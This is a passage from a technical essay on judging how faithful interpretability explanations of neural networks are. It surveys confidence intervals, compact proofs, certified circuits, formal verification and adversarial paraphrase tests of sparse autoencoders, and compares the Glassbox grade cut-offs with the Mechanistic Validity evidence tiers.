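The tools then give each weight a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the weight with 95% probability under the tool's assumptions. They also estimate how badly the formula fits. In an example about whether a defendant would be rearrested, the intervals overlapped after 100 variants, so it was unclear which input mattered most. After 2,000 variants, the input "female" clearly mattered most. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many variants.

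Slack and colleagues tested the intervals on 13 sets of cases, treating the weight that the same formula gets from 10,000 variants as the true weight. With 100 variants, the BayesLIME intervals contained the true weight 91–97% of the time, and the BayesSHAP intervals 88–98%. The test shows that a short run can predict the result of a long one, but it doesn't show that adding up weights is a good description of the model. Slack and colleagues also prove that as the number of variants grows, the interval shrinks to zero while the formula's bias remains.

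One applicant in the loan model fails both the income check and the postcode check. The tool randomly switches each check between "fail" and "pass" and, for simplicity, counts all variants equally.

| Model's rule | Weight of income, 100 variants | Weight of income, 10,000 variants | What happens if only the income improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if either check fails | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.51 | Still refused |
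| Refuse only if both fail | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.51 | Approved |

The weight is 0.5 under both rules. Failing the income check raises the refusal rate from 50% to 100% under the "or" rule, and from 0% to 50% under the "and" rule. The interval is narrow and correct for the average effect, but an applicant can't use it to find out whether a higher income would help. The error term does show that the formula fits badly. The formula is off by 0.25 for every combination of the two checks, however many variants the tool tries, so a report that prints the interval should print the error too. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may describe strongly non-linear models badly.

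Bootstrap intervals also can't detect a fault in the formula, because they measure how much a score depends on the choice of prompts. The tester draws hundreds of new samples from the test prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score for each sample. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. For Mahale's comprehensiveness, it would be roughly 17% to 27%. For sufficiency, it would be 100% to 100% because the standard deviation was zero, even though Mahale never ran the six heads alone.

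A confidence interval also needs enough prompts. An example in Glassbox's documentation gives a sufficiency of 0.82, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.91, calculated from two prompts. Resampling two prompts can produce only three different averages, though a comment in the example recommends using at least 20 prompts.

### Confident or unsure, faithful or unfaithful

Suppose the loan model also gives a probability of refusal. This is 99% when an applicant clearly fails a check, but only 55% when the income is just below the threshold and the postcode is not on the list.

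| | Model is 99% sure | Model is 55% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | Income far too low: "The income was too low" | Income just below the threshold: "The income was slightly too low" |
| Unfaithful explanation | Good income but a listed postcode: "The applicant missed earlier repayments" | Income just below the threshold: "The applicant missed earlier repayments" |

The reader can find a case's column from the probability, but finding its row requires testing the explanation, for instance by raising the income and running the model again.

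Real cases can be harder to classify. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which broke the principle even though its explanation had sounded like a firm rule.

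In another dilemma, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily. That could be a faithful explanation from an unsure model. A tester could check this by repeating the question many times, since an arbitrary choice should not consistently favour men or women. The prediction test would undervalue such an explanation, because nobody can reliably predict an arbitrary choice.

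### When to report confidence

If the reader will act on the model's answer, the report should include the answer's probability and the model's calibration on similar cases. A loan applicant whose decision had a probability of 55% should know that it was close, since a small change in income could reverse it. A near-tie also gives the grader a reason to withhold any score that divides by the logit difference.

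A model's confidence in its output is not a reason to raise an explanation's grade. Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal is that the income was too low, and another is that the applicant missed earlier repayments. The model's probability for the refusal is the same whichever explanation is offered, so a bonus for confidence would raise the grades of a true and a false explanation equally. It would also favour explanations of confident mistakes over equally good explanations of correct answers given with less confidence.

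Mayne and colleagues' correlation is a weak reason to raise an explanation's grade for stated confidence, though the case is better for the proprietary models. Over all 18 models, high confidence was associated with only 1.7 points more than medium, and a grader who can change the input and rerun the model can test the explanation directly. Stated confidence could still help an auditor who has thousands of explanations and time to test a few hundred. If a pilot on the auditor's own cases shows that low confidence goes with worse explanations, it makes sense to test the low-confidence ones first.

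## What can be proved about an explanation

All the scores so far come from a finite number of tests, so the next input could always be an exception. A certificate rules out exceptions within a stated set:

for every input x in the set, error(x) ≤ bound

Suppose an explanation predicts a model's output on 1,000 possible inputs. It is off by 0.02 on 999 of them and by 3 on the last one. The average error is 0.023. A tester who draws 100 inputs at random will miss the bad one 90% of the time and report an average of 0.02. But nobody could prove a bound of 0.5, because the smallest true bound is 3. (Statistical tests of circuits and the guarantees for neuron labels lie somewhere in between, since they hold with a stated probability for inputs drawn at random.)

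If a set of inputs is too large to check one at a time, a program called a verifier can work with ranges instead. Suppose two units both copy an input between −1 and 1, and the output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit will calculate that the output is between −2 and 2, which is true but loose. To get a tighter bound, it must also use the fact that both units copy the same input. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is so loose that it excludes nothing, such as "the accuracy is at least 0%".

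### Better explanations, shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this link between understanding and tightness to test explanations. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible sequences.

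In their explanation of the models, the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next one down, and copies whatever it attends to. They used this explanation and the model's structure to shorten the proof in two steps. First, they proved that a model gets a sequence right if it gets a related group of simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers, which leaves far fewer cases to check. Second, they set the parts that the explanation treats as unimportant to their most harmful possible values, whereas optimal ablation looks for the least harmful value.

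| Proof | Computing operations | Proved accuracy (average over models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about unimportant parts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate the direct path from input to output, with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

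The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. All five proofs are valid and the models are equally accurate in every row, so the differences in guaranteed accuracy come from what the proofs leave out.

These theorems bound the share of sequences that a model gets right. That share is an average over the entire set, so it has no sampling error. But a reader who knows only the 95.3% figure can't tell whether it includes a particular sequence.

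Among proofs of about the same length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using the bound's tightness to grade how faithful an explanation is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also favour compact proofs for evaluating explanations, because they reward accuracy and simplicity together.

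*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example of such a grade, for small networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting explanations of how networks do this. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a third, which incorporates parts of both, and wrote a verifier that takes a model and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The verifier does not assume the explanation is true, so a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it wrong. With the new explanation, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, three times faster than running every input. With the earlier explanations, they could obtain only vacuous bounds.

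A tight bound from a short proof is stronger evidence for an explanation than a high ablation score, because it is hard to get without real understanding. The evidence is one-sided, though, since a vacuous bound might mean either that the explanation is wrong or that nobody has found a good way to turn it into a proof.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. An explanation never fits a network exactly, and each part leaves a small error. In practice these errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but unless the analyst knows why, they have to assume in the proof that the errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues replaced three matrices in their one-layer model with simple approximations, the error bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the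 real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors don't build up.

More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a recipe for building a proof from a crosscoder, a replacement model that describes many layers with one shared set of features. The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

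error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound on the total error is 0.7 after three layers and 102.3 after ten.

So far, people have had to write a separate proof for each model and task, but this recipe could in principle work for any model that has a crosscoder. Its bounds are vacuous for the whole model, though not within a single MLP layer. Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this training raised the strongest feature's share of the activity at a neuron from 30% to 80% and increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. The bounds become somewhat tighter,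 but are still too loose to be useful for the whole model.

### A proof that the circuit is stable

Two methods published in 2026 attach certificates to circuits, but they certify different things. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the sensitivity to the dataset that Méloux and colleagues measured. Their procedure works with any circuit-finding tool:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, such as 60%, and run the tool on what remains.
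2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the tool includes each head, neuron or edge.
3. Certify a part as "in" if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold, such as 95%, and as "out" if the share of votes against it is. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

According to their theorem, with 99.9% confidence, a certified decision stays the same for every dataset that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or substitutions:

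r = log(1.5 − threshold) ÷ log(deletion probability), rounded down

With the settings above, r is 1 because one changed example appears in only 40% of the random subsets. It can therefore lower a part's share from 95% to no lower than 55%, which is still a majority. Two changed examples could affect 64% of the subsets and reverse the vote. Anani and colleagues report values of r up to 59, but with a 95% threshold this requires deleting about 99% of the examples each time, so it is practical only for large datasets.

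The formula guarantees that the majority can't reverse, which is slightly less than the theorem states. It doesn't guarantee that a second analyst would get the same certified circuit. Suppose the tool leaves out a head whenever its data includes one odd sentence. Without that sentence, the head gets 100% of the votes and is certified. If someone adds the sentence to the dataset, it will be in 40% of the subsets, so the head's share drops to 60%. The head keeps its majority but falls below the threshold, so repeating the procedure would drop it from the circuit.

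For GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit for the Mary and John task got every answer right with 12.9% of the model's edges, while the ordinary circuit needed 30%. On the later-year task, the certified circuit needed 1% and the ordinary one 4%. With caching, certification takes about 2.4 times as much computation as running the tool once.

The results for image classifiers look even better, but they are harder to interpret. On difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 model was right 7% of the time, and its certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept. However, they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on images of crocodiles. A circuit that faithfully explains the model should also get most of these photographs wrong, as the model does.

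The theorem does not require the circuit to be correct. A tool that ignored its data and always returned the same head would be certified for any number of edits. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake certified explanations for "complete or definitive accounts of model behavior", when these explanations capture only part of the computation.

### A proof that the circuit matches the model

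Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify the match between a fixed circuit and the model. They define two properties, each with a tolerance δ:

- **Input robustness.** For every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to the pixels of an image, the circuit's output is within δ of the model's. The parts outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero.
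- **Patching robustness.** The input is one of a stated list, and the parts outside the circuit can take any values that they would have on some input in a region. The circuit's output stays within δ of the model's throughout.

The second property deals with the sensitivity to replacement values that affects ablation scores, because it covers a whole range of values at once.

To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, and have a verifier bound the difference between the two outputs. They start with the whole model as the circuit and test one part at a time, removing it only if the verifier can prove that the property still holds without it. For comparison, they run the same search but check sampled inputs instead of requiring a proof.

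| Images | Parts in circuit (sampled) | Parts in circuit (proved) | Sampled circuits that are robust over the whole region | Time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

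The proved circuits are all robust by construction, but most circuits that passed on samples failed on some nearby input. Fixing this took at most about three extra parts on average. Results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or averages were robust to the full range of replacement values. The search with samples took less than a second.

Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things. Removing any single part of a circuit may break the match, even though removing two parts together does not. For example, if one unit copies the right answer and two others add and cancel the same irrelevant signal, removing either of the two alone does damage, but removing both does none. The simple search avoids this problem if adding parts to a good circuit can never make it bad. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition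 holds when the circuit must have both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of allowed activity is also allowed. Even then, a completely different circuit might be smaller.

The regions are small neighbourhoods around particular images, and the networks are much smaller than GPT-2. Text is also less suited to this approach, because most points near a word's vector don't correspond to any word.

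### Inputs that provably don't matter

Verifiers can also certify an explanation that lists inputs. The explanation is provably sufficient if fixing the listed inputs guarantees the same prediction however the others vary within a stated range. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) illustrates this with a small, nine-input tumour classifier.

The verifier checks the inputs in order. It proves that the first five can all vary by up to 0.6 without changing the prediction. When the sixth varies too, it finds a case where the prediction changes, so the sixth belongs in the explanation. It runs out of time on the seventh, so the standard method treats that input as important and holds it fixed. The verifier then proves that the eighth doesn't matter and runs out of time again on the ninth. The method returns inputs 6, 7 and 9 as the explanation,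 although the verifier has shown only that input 6 can change the prediction.

De Palma and colleagues instead mark the seventh input as "unknown" and let it keep varying. The verifier then finds changed predictions for the eighth and ninth inputs, so the result is three inputs that can change the prediction (6, 8 and 9) and one unknown (7). The eighth input switched from irrelevant to important because the seventh was free to vary with it, so a claim that an input doesn't matter depends on which other inputs can change.

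This approach produced informative explanations for image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of units. For one handwritten digit, the standard explanation covered much of the image, mostly because the verifier timed out. The pixels that could provably change the answer formed a small, recognisable pattern. Any report that uses a verifier should likewise distinguish "disproved" from "not proved in time".

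### Attacks on replacement models

Most explanations of larger language models come from replacement models, which raises the question of whether their features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five model families. They tested sparse autoencoders and also transcoders, a kind of replacement model that imitates the output of an MLP. The test sentences came from Wikipedia, and each had one target word. They reworded the text in three ways:

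- minor: replace one word with a synonym from a dictionary database;
- medium: replace every content word before the target;
- major: have a language model rephrase the sentence but keep the target word.

They then searched for the case that most changed which 20 features were most active. They measured the overlap between the new 20 and the original 20 with the Jaccard index, as Méloux and colleagues did for circuits. In the table, the first figure is the average over layers and the second is for the worst layer.

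| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.31 / 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.30 |
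| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.26 | 0.42 / 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 / 0.37 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.70 means that about 16 of the 20 features remain, 0.27 means eight or nine, and 0.05 means two. The paper's headline drops of 73% and 95% both come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, which did far worse than most of the others.

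The attack is also less realistic than the word "paraphrase" suggests. Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations for all the reworded versions of a sentence, then let the attack choose any combination of values between the lowest and highest recorded for each activation. Such a combination may not match any actual sentence, which is the same problem as with interventions that combine normal values into an abnormal state. In their main example, a request about culturing a sample in a laboratory has four features related to biology among its top eight. The text describes all four disappearing after a trivial change from "someone" to "somebody". But the appendix only shows that they disappeared at a point the attack found within the limits, not that the new sentence itself has this effect.

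Another reason not to blame the replacement models for all of the change is that the model itself changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. A faithful explanation should change when the model does, as Ladner and Althoff point out. A fairer test of the replacement models would use only the 79% of paraphrases for which the prediction stayed the same.

### The certified gap

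A replacement with stable features can still be useless. Ladner and Althoff imagine one whose features are always the same harmless ones, whatever the input, so its overlap would be a perfect 1. They therefore also certify that, for every combination of activations within the limits, no number in the replacement's output differs from the corresponding number in the model's output by more than δ.

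The verifier encloses all possible differences in a simple shape and checks whether the shape fits within δ. It repeats this with other values of δ to find the smallest one it can prove. An attack then searches for the largest actual difference it can find, which gives a lower limit. The true worst case lies between the two. For GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so loose proofs alone don't explain the increase. Each check took a little over a minute on a laptop.

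Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder for layer 6, with a penalty on the size of the enclosed set of differences. The proved bound became about 90% smaller, and the number of active features on ordinary sentences dropped from 74 to 14, which makes the explanation easier to read. (The paper also reports that the volume of possible errors shrank by a factor of 10⁷⁷⁹. This is the same 90%, multiplied across 768 dimensions.)

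This is a real improvement, but the results vary a lot. In one set of results for the retrained autoencoder, the median bound was about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 870. When they allowed every activation to vary by the same fixed amount, the benefit depended on that amount:

| Allowed change in each activation | Median bound before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
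| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

In the first row, where the activations hardly vary, retraining nearly tripled the bound. The retrained autoencoder seems to make fewer extreme errors on unusual inputs but to be less accurate on ordinary ones. That might suit an auditor who worries about attacks better than someone explaining everyday behaviour.

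Retraining barely improved the guarantees for the features themselves. The verifier could guarantee only that at least two or three of the top 20 would stay there under every allowed change. More may stay, but nobody can say with certainty which ones.

Each proof also covers only one layer. The limits for each layer come from recorded activations, not from a proof about what earlier layers can produce, so an unrecorded combination of synonyms might fall outside them. To certify the whole model, the verifier would have to show that everything one block can output falls within the limits assumed for the next. For layer 6, the limits are about five times too narrow. Ladner and Althoff also note that a replacement can be faithful and still have no feature for something dangerous that the model represents.

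### What each certificate covers

| Certificate | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | The model's accuracy over all inputs is at least the stated figure | Whether a weak bound is the fault of the explanation or the proof; anything beyond toy models |
| Certified circuit | A few changes to the dataset can't reverse the majority vote on a part | Whether the circuit is correct or complete |
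| Input-robust circuit | Circuit and model agree within δ across a region of inputs | Inputs outside the region; other replacement values; other circuits that agree too |
| Patching-robust circuit | They agree for a whole range of replacement values | Inputs that are not on the list |
| Provably sufficient inputs | The other inputs can't change the prediction within a stated range | How the model uses the listed inputs; larger changes |
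| Certified gap | One layer's replacement stays within δ of the original | The rest of the model; whether labels are right; missing features |

None of these certificates proves that an explanation is complete or that its wording is accurate.

### Whether worst-case guarantees can scale

Optimists can point out that the limits have moved quickly. The tools that certify circuits rely on general-purpose verifiers, which improve every year as their developers compete on shared benchmarks. Ladner and Althoff certified an autoencoder with 131,072 features for a Llama model with over a billion parameters, though with looser bounds than for GPT-2. Developers could also train models to be easier to verify. Proofs are becoming less laborious to write, too. Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to formalise theirs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

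Even with faster proof-writing, someone still has to find a reason why small errors don't add up. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose looking for that reason in physics. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, and a set of methods called renormalisation describes when fine details stop mattering at a larger scale. Greenspan and colleagues want to sort a network's features in the same way, into a few that matter for a chosen behaviour and many that don't. The guarantee would then be that no change confined to the unimportant features, however unlikely or harmful, can alter the behaviour by more than a set amount.

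That would replace thousands of separate worst-case assumptions with a single bound, which compact proofs lack. But so far it is a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense, and they expect rigorous results in toy models first. The guarantee they consider reasonably achievable is probabilistic, which is weaker than their title suggests. Gross and colleagues also suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. If they are right that many errors cancel for no describable reason, such guarantees may be the best anyone can do for large models.

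A grader can already certify a narrow claim by testing every input it covers. With a list of 100 names and fixed places and objects, Wang and colleagues' 15 templates produce 148,500 sentences. GPT-2 Small is small enough to run on all of them twice, once intact and once with everything outside the circuit set to fixed values. The largest difference between the two runs is then an exact certified bound for that set of sentences.

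## Turning the evidence into a grade

A grader usually has several numbers that disagree, such as the 100% sufficiency and 22% comprehensiveness of Mahale's six heads, and a grading scheme is a rule for settling the disagreement. Glassbox does this with cut-offs. Version 4.2.6 has the following scale:

| Grade | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 | Advice attached to the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
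| A | above 0.80 | above 0.60 | 0.80 or more | Full explanation available |
| B | above 0.65 | above 0.40 | 0.65 or more | Partial explanation, monitor the system |
| C | above 0.40 | above 0.20 | 0.50 or more | Limited explanation, keep a human in charge |
| D | 0.40 or less | 0.20 or less | below 0.50 | Insufficient, consider changing the model |

The table has no rule for columns that disagree, although a note beneath it describes the thresholds as based on F1. Mahale's results show why a rule is needed:

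| | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cited heads | 100.0% (A) | 22.0% (C) | 36.0% (D) |
| Six random heads | 46.7% (C) | 28.8% (C) | 35.6% (D) |

Both sets get a D if the grade is based on F1 or on the worst column, and a C if it is based on the middle grade. The cited heads get the higher grade only if their sufficiency outweighs the other two numbers, and sufficiency is the least certain of the three. Glassbox's documentation describes the 100% as the result of running the circuit with everything else corrupted, but Mahale's paper defines it as a sum of separate contributions.

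The advice attached to a D is also odd. GPT-2 Small chose the right name in all 50 sentences, so a low grade for a list of six heads is a reason to look for a better list before changing the model.

Suppose instead that an explanation has to pass all three columns. If sufficiency can't exceed 1, a given F1 requires a minimum comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness ≥ F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

This is 0.67 for an A, 0.48 for a B and 0.33 for a C. All three are higher than the cut-offs in the comprehensiveness column, so that column would never change a grade. The same formula can also be used to check published scores. The F1 of 0.89 on Glassbox's website requires a comprehensiveness of at least 0.80, but the documentation gives 0.37 for the same sentence, so the two results can't come from the same circuit and the same test.

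### How the arithmetic changes the letter

For the Mary and John sentence, the documentation lists a sufficiency of 0.80, a comprehensiveness of 0.372 and an F1 of 0.488, which are inconsistent with each other.

| Calculation | F1 | Grade by F1 |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.488 | D |
| 2 × 0.80 × 0.372 ÷ (0.80 + 0.372) | 0.508 | C |
| The same with a sufficiency of 1.00 | 0.542 | C |

The 0.80 is a fast approximation, and the documentation gives about 1.00 for the exact value. An F1 of 0.488 would need a sufficiency of 0.71, so rounding doesn't explain the gap. Averaging F1 scores over many sentences can give a different result from computing F1 on the averages, but the documentation also shows the same three figures as the output for one sentence. Elsewhere, the documentation lists an F1 of 0.64 for a sufficiency of 1.00 and a comprehensiveness of 0.22. The correct F1 is 0.36, which lowers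 the grade from a C to a D.

Two of the seven grades in the documentation's benchmark tables are higher than they should be under the F1 cut-offs. The loan prompt contains a credit score of 620 and a request for the bank's decision.

| Prompt | Model | F1 | Published grade | Grade by the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 Small | 0.488 | C | D |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 Medium | 0.279 | D | D |
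| Mary and John | GPT-2 Large | 0.159 | D | D |
| Loan | GPT-2 Small | 0.61 | B | C |
| Loan | GPT-2 Medium | 0.65 | B | B |
| Loan | GPT-Neo-125M | 0.57 | C | C |
| Loan | Pythia-160M | 0.59 | C | C |

An unstated rule for combining the column grades wouldn't fix this. On the loan prompt, GPT-2 Small has a sufficiency of 0.73 and Pythia-160M has 0.71. Their F1 scores imply a comprehensiveness of about 0.52 and 0.50. Both models get B, B and C on the three columns, but GPT-2 Small has a published grade of B and Pythia-160M has a C. All seven published grades would fit an F1 scale with the B cutoff at 0.60 and the C cutoff somewhere between 0.28 and 0.49, so the tables may be left over from an earlier version.

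Small differences like these can matter because Glassbox includes an add-on that blocks a software update if the grade is too low. The documentation's example sets the minimum at B. GPT-2 Small's loan explanation would pass with its published grade but fail with the grade the cut-offs give.

Mahale's documentation calls the thresholds "research-defined" and states that no EU regulator has endorsed them. It describes them as a way to decide which documentation needs attention, not as pass marks, and warns that a grade rests on a single test prompt. That warning matters because comprehensiveness varied widely across Mahale's 50 sentences, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and sufficiency is always 100%, about a quarter of the sentences would get at least a C on F1, while the average gets a D.

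Glassbox has tools that would make the grade more informative. They reject samples of fewer than 20 prompts, repeat the test with four kinds of corruption, and check whether F1 drops on prompts the analyst set aside. None of these results appears in the table of grades.

### What the harmonic mean hides

An F1 of 0.36 can describe very different explanations:

| Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 | Likely situation |
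|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.36 | The parts are enough, but others can replace them |
| 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 | The model can't do without the parts, but they do little alone |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | The parts are neither enough nor essential |

An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour would prefer the explanation in the second row, since removing the parts it names does that, while someone who wants a small model that reproduces the behaviour would prefer the one in the first row. The harmonic mean is sensibly meant to stop an explanation from earning a high score by citing the whole network or by doing well on only one measure, but it treats a shortfall in either measure as the same fault.

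Publishing both scores solves this particular problem. It doesn't solve the problem of where to draw the lines.

### What would justify a cut-off

A threshold of 0.80 is meaningful if explanations that score above it are right more often than those that score below it. This has to be tested, and the result depends on the method, the kind of network and what counts as "right". Glassbox's documentation cites Wang and colleagues for its thresholds, but they didn't calculate an F1 score or test how often high-scoring explanations are correct.

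Even a cut-off that passes such a test can stop working once people have a reason to aim for it. Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can be inflated without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. A developer whose software update depends on getting a B has a motive to do this. So a cut-off that separated right explanations from wrong ones in research needs to be tested again once it is in use.

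### Five tiers in place of a score

Mechanistic Validity, a framework published as a website, instead grades claims that certain parts of a model carry out a certain computation. It sorts these claims into tiers, each of which requires specific kinds of evidence. The site lists no author or organisation, so readers have to judge the scheme by its reasoning, without considering anyone's expertise or interests.

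Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out the requirements, and each tier adds to those of the tier before it. The examples come from Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, which grades 13 published claims.

| Tier | Evidence it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A precise claim, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement | Labels for autoencoder features |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablating the parts changes the behaviour more than ablating the same number of random parts | Wang and colleagues' 26 heads |
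| 3. Mechanistically supported | The parts are enough alone, ablating them mostly spares other tasks, and the result repeats | None of the 13 |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new kinds of prompts or other model sizes | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
| 5. Validated within scope | The function of every part is known, a new numerical prediction has come true, and the mechanism fails where it should | A one-layer network that does modular addition |

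Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* requires methods that fail in different ways. Running activation patching twice with different settings counts only as replication, because the same flaw can distort both runs. For induction heads, suitable methods include reading the weights, watching the heads form during training and ablating them. If ablation turned out to exaggerate the heads' importance, the evidence from the weights would still stand.

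So far, only explanations of toy models have reached Tier 5. One explains a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Researchers found that the network adds numbers by converting them into waves. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* lists the prediction that the network's confidence would rise and fall at regular intervals, and it did. The explanation doesn't extend to multiplication, and the network can't multiply, so the claim's limit has been tested too.

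Two other verdicts are not part of the ranking. A claim is "underdetermined" if rival explanations fit the evidence about equally well. It is "disconfirmed" if a prediction fails, if the measurement itself produced the effect, or if the thing being explained can't be separated from something else. In the loan model, "unit 12 reads the postcode" and "unit 12 reads the applicant's age" both score 100% on the test file, so both get an A on the Glassbox scale. Under Mechanistic Validity, the verdict is "underdetermined", and the grader has to name the rivals and an experiment that would distinguish them. This is clearly more useful to anyone who needs to know whether the model discriminates by age.

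### Why tiers, and whether they work

*Verdicts* argues that a score such as 0.73 suggests more precision than the evidence has. Going from one experiment to several independent methods that agree is a change in kind, which a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 doesn't convey. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* adds that circuits with the same score can have different strengths. One might have excellent ablation results in a single model, while another has weaker results in two families of models.

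The framework also has a weakest-link rule, which bases the tier on the worst of five kinds of validity: whether the claim is coherent, whether the parts cause the behaviour, whether the result generalises, whether the measurements are reliable and whether the interpretation fits the evidence. More ablation results therefore can't compensate for an untested interpretation. This removes one way to game a grade that remains in Glassbox, where a user can raise F1 by improving whichever of its two component scores is easier to improve.

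But the tiers rely on judgement, and the site applies its rules inconsistently. *Verdicts* puts the later-year circuit in Tier 3, while *Case Studies* puts it in Tier 2. The docstring circuit is the standard example of "underdetermined" on one page and is in Tier 2 on the other. Since the same circuit appears in two tiers on one site, independent graders will probably disagree too.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of Wang and colleagues' circuit has similar problems. It concludes that the circuit is "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported", although the rules allow no position between tiers. It also misreads the figure of 87% as the share of the logit difference lost when the circuit is ablated, but 87% is the share that remains when the circuit runs alone. According to *Verdicts*, unreliable measurement keeps a claim in Tier 1. The case study found no confidence interval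 for the 87% but still awarded Tier 2, presumably because it treats a missing reliability test differently from a failed one.

Some of its criticisms are more useful than the tier. Nobody had checked whether ablating the 26 heads damages other tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. The case study's grid of three circuits and four tasks has a result in only one of its 12 cells. This gap could matter, because Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own heads and blocks did hardly more damage to that task than removing another task's.

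The order of the tiers can also give a true claim too low a grade, because no claim can leave Tier 1 without evidence that the model needs the cited parts. In the network where units A and B both copy the input, "A is enough to turn the output on" is true and easy to prove. But ablating A changes nothing, so the claim stays in Tier 1 however much evidence supports it. Redundancy lowers the grade for the same reason that it lowers F1. A grader can avoid this by requiring evidence of necessity only when the explanation claims it.

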